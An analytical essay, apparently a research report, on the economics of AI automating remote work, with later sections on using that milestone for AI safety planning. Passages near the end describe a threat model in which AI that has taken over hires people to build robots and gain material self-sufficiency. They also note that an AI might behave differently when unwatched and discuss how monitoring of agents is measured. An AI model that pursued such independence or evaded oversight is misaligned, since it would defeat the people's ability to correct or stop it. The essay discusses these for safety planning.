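Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), instead of r. The elasticity measures how strongly employers respond to prices. If remote work becomes 10% cheaper relative to other work and the elasticity is 0.5, employers use about 5% more of it relative to other work. If the elasticity is 2, they use about 20% more.

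If the elasticity is below 1, work that becomes abundant earns a shrinking share of income. This happened to farming after machines took it over, and farming now makes up only 1% to 2% of US GDP. If the elasticity is above 1, the share grows. Barnett's example is British textiles, which became a bigger part of the economy after power looms made cloth cheap.

Barnett sets a at 0.34, his estimate of the remote share of US job tasks. Suppose AI multiplies remote work by 1,000 and nothing else changes. If the elasticity is 0.5, r is −1 and the calculation is short:

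Y = 1 ÷ (0.34/1,000 + 0.66) = 1.51

The first term in the brackets is now close to zero, so more AI would barely raise output. Output cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.66 (about 1.52) times its starting level.

If the elasticity is exactly 1, r is zero and the formula becomes R^a × N^(1 − a), so output rises 10.5-fold (1,000^0.34). If the elasticity is 10, r is 0.9 and output rises about 300-fold.

| Elasticity | Output if remote work rises 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
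|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 31 | 303 |

The disagreement about elasticity matters much less in the 10-fold column, where the highest result is about three times the lowest, than in the 1,000-fold column, where it is about 250 times the lowest. An estimate for the first few years after the milestone should therefore start with how many AI workers the available chips could run. Barnett estimates that ten billion digital workers running continuously would need about 250 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and thinks the world could have that much computing power in the early 2030s.

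These results assume that everyone who loses a remote job stops working. Barnett assumes that half of them move to other work. Out of every 100 workers, 34 start in remote work and 66 in other work. If 17 people move, N rises from 66 to 83, or by 26%. At an elasticity of 0.5, output then rises 1.9-fold instead of 1.5-fold. At an elasticity of 10, the move makes almost no difference, because the economy hardly needs the extra in-person work. The calculation also assumes that people who move are immediately as productive as the average worker in their new occupation.

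The value of a is also uncertain, because it should be a share of pay, not of tasks. The earlier estimates of remote work's share of US wages were 23% (work done at home now) and 46% (the emergency standard). With a 1,000-fold increase and nobody changing jobs, output grows by a factor of 1.3 or 1.9, respectively, if the elasticity is 0.5, and by a factor of 4.9 or 24 if it is 1.

### Barnett's case for a high elasticity

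Nobody has measured the elasticity between remote and other work directly, so Barnett looked for indirect evidence.

The first piece of evidence comes from the pandemic, when about a third of US workers switched to remote work in 2020. Output fell by about 9% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, but it should have collapsed if remote work were a poor replacement for in-person work. Barnett suspects that much of the fall came from people who stopped working altogether. Fitting the production function to US data since 2008 gave an elasticity of 12.9, which he advises readers to take "with a huge grain of salt".

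He also looked at skilled and unskilled labour, assuming that jobs requiring a degree are more likely to be remote. A review of 72 studies collected 682 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between the two. Most were between 1 and 3, but researchers seemed to publish low estimates more readily than high ones, and correcting for this gave a value nearer 4. The comparison is loose, since surgeons are highly skilled but usually have to work in person, while call-centre workers can work remotely and often have no degree.

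For a pessimistic case, Barnett used the substitution between food and everything else people buy. Other goods can't feed people, so food is hard to replace, and economists often set the elasticity of substitution between them at about 0.5.

Barnett concluded that full automation of remote work would very probably more than double US output. He thought a tenfold rise was probable and didn't rule out a hundredfold one. Doubling output over a decade requires growth of about 7% a year, and a tenfold rise requires about 26%. By comparison, income per person has grown by an average of roughly 2% a year since 1870.

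An elasticity far below 12.9 would still produce the tenfold forecast. About 1 is enough if remote work rises 1,000-fold, and about 1.4 is enough if it rises 100-fold. Someone who rejects the pandemic estimate but accepts the studies of skilled labour could still reach Barnett's conclusion, if the elasticity stays the same as AI becomes abundant.

### The reply about accountants and bricklayers

*Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025, disputes that last assumption. An elasticity describes how employers respond to a small change from current conditions. Economists often treat it as constant for convenience, which does little harm for small changes, but a 1,000-fold increase is far outside anything they have observed.

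The reply uses a model of two industries, accounting and bricklaying, to show what could go wrong. Suppose the economy uses 100 hours of work, 34 in accounting firms and 66 in bricklaying firms. Three-quarters of the accounting hours are remote, but only a quarter of the bricklaying hours are, so the economy uses 42 remote hours and 58 non-remote hours. Neither kind of firm can replace remote hours with non-remote hours or vice versa, but customers will readily buy more accounting and less bricklaying if accounting becomes cheaper relative to bricklaying.

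When AI makes remote work cheaper, accounting becomes cheaper relative to bricklaying, and customers switch from bricklaying to accounting. People who used to lay bricks take in-person jobs at accounting firms. An economist who looked only at the totals would see employers using much more remote work after a small fall in its price, and would measure an elasticity of about 10.

But once all customers have switched to accounting, no further switching is possible, and each 100 hours' worth of accounting still needs 25 hours of in-person work. The 58 in-person hours can therefore support at most 232 hours' worth of accounting, so output stops growing at about 2.3 times its starting level, however much AI the economy adds. By then the measured elasticity has fallen below 1.

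The reply gives remote work's initial share in this example as 34%, but the chosen settings make it 42%. The error doesn't affect the argument, because the same reasoning with a 34% share gives a ceiling of about 2.6 (66 ÷ 25).

The stalling point depends almost entirely on how much in-person work the most remote industry still needs. If accounting needs only 1% in-person work, output in the model rises about 50-fold. The model therefore shows that a high elasticity today is compatible with an early stall, but not that an early stall is likely. To produce the 2.3-fold result, the elasticity between the two industries' products also has to be 44, which means customers would treat a tax return and a brick wall as nearly interchangeable.

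The reply's other objections are about the evidence. In 2020, people moved the tasks online that were easiest to move, so the shift doesn't show whether remote work can replace work like roofing. The US government also spent heavily to support the economy, so output fell less than it would have otherwise. Both factors would make the elasticity look higher than it is.

An elasticity of 0.5 isn't a safe lower limit either. Barnett took it from a study of inflation in developing countries, where it was more or less a guess between 0.34 and 0.6. Studies of how industries use one another's products often find elasticities much closer to zero. For example, a car maker with twice as many tyres but the same number of engines can't build any more cars.

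### Where Barnett's case survives

Barnett anticipated part of the objection about the pandemic. He accepted that output might have held up because a large share of work could already be done remotely, and people had gone to the office only for a small gain in productivity. He argued that remote work would then be a larger share of the economy, so automating it would still have a very large effect. This argument supports a doubling of output but not a tenfold rise. At an elasticity of 0.5, with nobody changing jobs, output doubles if remote work is half of the economy, but it rises tenfold only if remote work is 90% of it.

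The prediction that output would roughly double is better supported than the tenfold one. Output nearly doubles even in his pessimistic case, as long as half of the displaced workers find other jobs, and it more than doubles in the reply's own stalled economy. The reply also points out that remote jobs pay more than average, which would raise a, and that workers who change jobs raise the ceiling. A sceptic who expects much less than a doubling has to argue that the elasticity is well below 0.5 or that displaced workers can't change jobs.

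The objections about stimulus and easy tasks don't apply to the studies of skilled labour either, but these studies have the same problem with scale, because the number of graduates grew several-fold at most over the decades they cover.

Epoch AI has since built a fuller model of AI and growth, described in *GATE* (2025). Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the model produces surges in growth more easily than expected. This doesn't answer the reply, because the model still uses a single constant for how human and AI labour combine. *GATE* acknowledges this, and that the true pattern is probably richer and changes over time.

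### Weak links

Some growth economists start from an elasticity below 1 and call the tasks that hold output back "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the idea to cognitive work that a remote worker with a computer could do. They suppose that this work accounts for a third of GDP and that AI becomes infinitely good at it. The gain in output is then:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(e ÷ (1 − e))

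Here s is the share of GDP that AI takes over and e is the elasticity. The formula is Barnett's production function with R set to infinity.

| Elasticity | Cognitive work, a third of GDP | Software, 2% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.02 |
| 0.75 | 3.38 | 1.06 |

With Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3, infinitely good AI would make the economy only about 19% larger. Even if AI took over 95% of the economy, output would rise only 3.6-fold. Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only once the vast majority of the weak links are gone. Automating remote work removes many weak links but leaves most physical ones in place.

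The history of computing partly supports this view. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's point that today's desktop computers are about 100 million times more powerful than the best computers of the early 1970s. The people using them are not 100 million times more productive, and long-run US growth stayed near 2% a year. However, computers took over only a narrow set of tasks, and people still had to decide what to do with the results. AI that passed the milestone could also make those decisions in remote jobs.

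The calculation above assumes that the list of tasks AI can do stays fixed. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy where automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving as fast as they have across private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. That exception would apply to an economy that automated remote work but never automated physical work.

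These simulations are less reliable than the formula. To estimate the pace of past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks in each industry machines had taken over and when. In their accounts for private business, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the automation rate based on ChatGPT's answers was twice the true rate, that gap falls to 0.1 points.

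Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. For remote work, the disagreement is about how much in-person work each product still needs when remote work is almost free, which economists could measure industry by industry. A bank might need very little in-person work, while a hospital might need a great deal.

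Until someone measures this, a cautious estimate could use elasticities from 0.3 to 1, a 10-fold increase in remote work and Barnett's assumption that half of the displaced workers move. Output would then rise to between 1.5 and 2.5 times its current level. If that took ten years, it would add roughly 4% to 10% a year to ordinary growth. The range leaves out extra machines and buildings, which could raise it, and the time firms need to reorganise, which would delay the gains.

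### Pay in the work that stays human

Under the production function, a plumber would not gain the most if AI makes the economy grow very fast. In a competitive market, a worker's pay equals what one more worker would add to output. The table shows how pay changes when remote work rises 1,000-fold and nobody changes jobs.

| Elasticity | Output | Pay for other work | Pay for a fixed amount of remote work |
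|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | Almost nothing |
| 1 | 10.5 times | 10.5 times | 1% of the old level |
| 10 | 303 times | 1.8 times | 89% of the old level |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the economy grows by half but the plumber's pay more than doubles, because people who do in-person work now also receive the income that used to go to remote workers. At an elasticity of 10, the economy is 303 times larger but the plumber's pay less than doubles. Customers have such good alternatives to in-person work that it earns less than 1% of all income, and the owners of the AI get nearly everything else.

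This function leaves out capital, meaning machines, buildings and data centres. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, includes capital. It assumes that AI does only cognitive work, sets the elasticity at 0.5 and calculates what the US economy would look like at the start of 2030 in three scenarios. It counts management, professional, sales and office jobs as cognitive work, which is a broader group than fully remote jobs.

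| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in all other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

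Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for these scenarios. Even in the extreme one, AI does only about half of today's cognitive work, well short of the milestone. Workers as a group then earn almost exactly what they would have without AI, because workers in other jobs gain about as much as cognitive workers lose. Nearly all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital. A transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income.

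The result for wages depends heavily on how quickly the economy can add capital, such as vans and tools for electricians and data centres for AI. If investors can supply as much capital as anyone wants without requiring a higher return, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 30% above its level without AI. If capital is slow to arrive, the average wage is 9% below that level, even though GDP is 21% higher.

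The transition would probably be harder than these figures suggest. Korinek and colleagues assume that a manager who becomes a care worker immediately earns the normal wage for that job, with no reduction for inexperience. They also treat all workers within a group as identical, so the model can't show which in-person jobs would attract the most newcomers and have the smallest wage rises.

Workers' pay can rise even when their share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that further automation should raise wages in the United States and 11 other industrialised countries while reducing workers' share of output. It attributes 16% of the growth in US real wages from 1954 to 2019 to the falling share. But the estimate is for the average wage, so pay could still fall in some occupations, such as bookkeeping.

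The gains for in-person workers last only while machines can't do their jobs. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers an economy where AI can do all work, including physical work, and computing power keeps growing. A worker's pay then can't rise above the cost of the computing power and energy needed to do the same work. If a machine could rewire a kitchen for $200, an electrician couldn't charge much more than that, however rich the customers were. Restrepo expects average wages in this economy to be higher than before AI, but workers' share of total income to shrink towards zero.

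*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption, so that at least one essential physical task can't be automated with any amount of computing power. Production then always requires human labour. More likely, such tasks will stay expensive to automate for some years. An electrician's pay could therefore rise quickly after the remote-work milestone, then stop rising once robots can do the job cheaply. A wage forecast must also estimate when physical work will be automated.

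## What meeting the milestone would leave out

Physical work is the largest part of the economy that the milestone excludes, but even perfect robots couldn't take over all the excluded jobs, because some need a person, either because customers want one or because the law requires one.

### Jobs that need a person in the room

A home inspector has to be in the house to notice the smell of damp, but the buyer doesn't care who notices it, so a robot with good sensors could eventually do the job. A hospice patient who wants someone to hold their hand may want that person to be human. Solving Moravec's paradox would make robots more dexterous, but it would not change the patient's preference for a human.

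Trust matters in remote jobs too, but the 50-job test wouldn't measure it because the judges don't know who did the work. Suppose a human financial adviser and an AI each start with 100 clients and give equally good advice. If 5% of the human's clients leave each year, and 15% of the AI's leave because they would rather talk to a person, the human has 77 clients after five years and the AI has 44. The AI would still pass the test for that job. An employer might prefer the AI anyway if it were cheap enough, and clients' preference for a person might fade as they get used to the AI.

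### Roles that the law reserves for people

An AI could draft testimony, patent applications, board papers and bills, but a person would have to take responsibility for them. A witness in a US federal court must swear or affirm that they will tell the truth. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor under patent law. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, requires every company director to be a natural person, and members of Congress must be citizens aged at least 25.

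Under the definition proposed earlier, judges ignore licensing laws. That is the right choice for measuring ability, but any employment forecast based on the milestone has to account for the jobs that those laws reserve for people.

People in these roles may also end up deciding less than the law intends. Suppose an official has to sign every decision on a benefit claim, and AI drafts 200 decisions a day. In an eight-hour day, the official has 2.4 minutes for each, which is enough to spot a missing page but probably not a bad inference. The official can still be sued or dismissed, but the AI makes most of the decisions. The agency could measure how much control the official has by slipping in drafts with known errors and counting how many the official catches.

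### Chips, power and repairs

An AI that could do every remote job would still rely on people who mend power lines, replace failed servers and mine copper. A data centre that lost grid power would stop when its backup generators ran out of fuel. Chip failures would take much longer to shut it down. If 5% of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after 13 years.

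On 80,000 Hours, Cotra described how AI might end this dependence. Her account starts with AI that beats every human expert at remote tasks, which is more than the milestone requires. Such AI could probably use human physical labour to build robots for itself, which would then run the factories that make its chips, do the repairs and gather the raw materials. Cotra thought this might take a year or two, though she was very unsure how hard it would be. She expected automating physical work to be a goal whether people were still in control or the AIs had taken over.

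The first step needs little new technology, because many people already take instructions from managers they have never met. The baristas at the Stockholm café already take instructions from an AI. People who assemble robot parts needn't know or care that an AI designed them. The AI would need only those willing to work for the wage it offered, so people's ability to refuse is less reassuring than it sounds.

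*Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (80000_Hours, 2026) distinguishes three feedback loops: AI improves AI software, AI designs and makes chips, and AI runs the entire physical supply chain. An AI limited to remote work could run the first loop and design the chips in the second. The later loops are much harder. Cotra pointed out that chip factories contain machines that other machines built, and so on down to raw materials.

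The number of robots is also a problem for Cotra's timing. Going from China's 2026 target of about 10,000 humanoids and similar machines to ten million within two years would require deployment capacity to double every 2.4 months. At one doubling a year, the increase would take ten years. Very capable AI would speed up the engineering, but a couple of years looks optimistic for building a full supply chain.

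Material self-sufficiency means that AI and the machines it controls can make and maintain everything they run on. This requires automating the last few per cent of the work, which matters much less for profit. Suppose a chip factory employs 1,000 people and robots take over 99% of the work. The owner saves nearly all the wages, but production may still stop if the last ten people walk out. AI could therefore transform the economy while people kept some power to shut AI down, as long as enough of them agreed to use that power.

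### A famous proof and unfinished freelance work

AI can also be more capable than its failure to meet the milestone suggests. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about where a particular function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. That month, the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was 41.3% of projects, up from about one in six in July.

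The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof. Two of those programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

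*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports a result that few forecasters expected so soon. OpenAI had already solved one Millennium Prize Problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September, but according to Williams, a group of forecasters with strong records had put the chance of another being solved by the end of the year at 10%.

AI also writes most of the code at some leading AI companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. Google's figure for the share of new code generated by AI was 75% in April, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, and its engineers still had to approve that code.

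These shares don't show that AI does 80% of an engineer's job, or even that engineers write less code themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. If Claude wrote 80% of it, each engineer would write 1.6 times as much as before (20% of eight). Claude's share would have to exceed 87.5% before engineers wrote less than they used to.

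AI is much better at proofs than at floor plans partly because a computer can check a proof. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. With a perfect checker, it has a 99% chance of finding one within 500 attempts. A client won't look at 500 floor plans, so a 1% success rate is useless for floor plans. In practice, repeated attempts often fail in the same way, so the advantage is smaller than this, but still large.

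Another reason is that the AI had more help with the proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's account of how Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. On the Remote Labor Index, agents have to finish each project without guidance. But help can't explain the whole difference, because most of the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI released in October needed only a single prompt.

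Williams thinks AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Wedding planners deal with guests who reply late and relatives who disagree about the budget, and no program can check whether the plan is right.

### What a single threshold hides

An AI's abilities don't all improve together, so a single threshold is not enough. An AI that fails the test could matter more than one that passes. The two systems below are hypothetical.

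| | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs passed in the 50-job test | 46 | 20 |
| AI research | Like a junior researcher | Better than the best researchers |
| Finding security flaws | Like an ordinary technician | Better than the best hackers |
| Meets the milestone | Yes | No |
| Probable first effect | Employers replace office staff | AI improves faster and attacks become cheaper |

The 50-job test would probably not measure whether AI can do AI research. Suppose the leading AI companies employ 5,000 fully remote researchers in the United States. They would make up 0.03% of the 16.6 million Americans who work entirely at home, so a random sample of 50 jobs would have about a 1.5% chance of including one. Weighting by headcount makes sense for measuring how much remote work AI can do, but it gives almost no weight to the few jobs that could change how fast AI improves.

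### The case for using the milestone in safety planning

Safety planners need to know when AI could act effectively without people, and holding a job is good evidence that it can. To do a bookkeeper's job for a month, an AI has to keep track of its goals, get information from other people, handle accounts and recover from setbacks. An AI acting against its owner's wishes would need much the same skills to rent servers or hire a contractor, and producing a mathematical proof doesn't show whether it has them.

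The milestone also matters for AI companies' safety plans. According to 80000_Hours, the major companies intend to use AI to solve the problems that AI creates. Once AI can automate AI research, they would shift much of the AI labour to making AI systems safe and defending against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Cotra thinks they might have about 12 months between that point and uncontrollable superintelligence.

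She worries that the AI of that period might be good at AI research and bad at everything else, including safety research. If it took another nine months to become useful for the defensive work, only three of the 12 months would be left. A planner who tracked only AI research would miss this problem. A test across many remote jobs could reveal it if the test included jobs like those the plan depends on.

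### The case against

The main objection is that the milestone could come too late. METR (2026) warned in its review of Anthropic's risk report that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. By November, METR had evidence that this was happening. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR was confident that growth in computing power didn't explain this, and its best guess was that AI had caused much of the speedup.

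This happened although AI had not fully automated any of the research work that Anthropic measured. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the work (level 4 on Epoch AI's scale) in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that none of the work had reached level 5. Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so people should check a sample before relying on the figures.

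The faster progress METR found might not extend to messy tasks that are hard to grade, and most remote jobs are full of those. Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Planners should still take seriously the possibility that the milestone will arrive sooner. If it was four years away at the old pace, doubling the pace for all the relevant abilities would make it two.

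Cyberattack skills could also become dangerous well before AI is employable. An employer needs an AI that nearly always succeeds, but an attacker can try many targets and ignore the failures. An AI with a 1% chance of breaking into any one company would get into about five out of 500. Its successes would usually be easy to detect, as they are when Lean checks an AI's proofs.

Passing a job trial also wouldn't show that an AI is safe. The trial measures how well the AI works while managers are judging it, and it might behave differently when it has more access and nobody is watching it.

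### Other markers

Some researchers want to use a measurement from inside the AI companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits.

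A company can measure a model's loss long before anyone could run a month-long job trial. However, loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly at hacking or AI research, and a company that had reached its loss limit could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning.

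Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The remote-work milestone leaves out oversight. IT之家 reports that in August, Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. Another system flags about 100,000 conversations a week, of which roughly 50 go to a person. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how many harmful actions the systems missed, which Anthropic could estimate by planting some.

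Cotra wants companies to report their best internal scores every three months, including scores on hacking, rather than only when they release a model. She also wants to know how much of their code is both written and reviewed by AI. These figures would give earlier warning than the milestone, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before customers see it.

The remote-work milestone is therefore a poor choice as the only trigger for safety measures, though it is useful for some decisions.

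| Decision | Evidence to use |
|---|---|
| When to restrict a model's hacking abilities | Success in attack tests that allow many attempts |
| When to tighten control over AI-led research | The share of research that AI leads, and how fast models are improving |
| Whether AI can staff a large defensive effort | Job trials in safety research, security and public health |
| Whether people could still stop AI by withholding labour | The share of chip-making, power and repair work that needs people |

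Using several triggers means more false alarms. If each of the four had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm each year, there would be a 34% chance of at least one. Companies could tolerate that if each alarm led to a narrow response. A false alarm about hacking might delay a model's public release by a few weeks, but it wouldn't have to stop all AI research.
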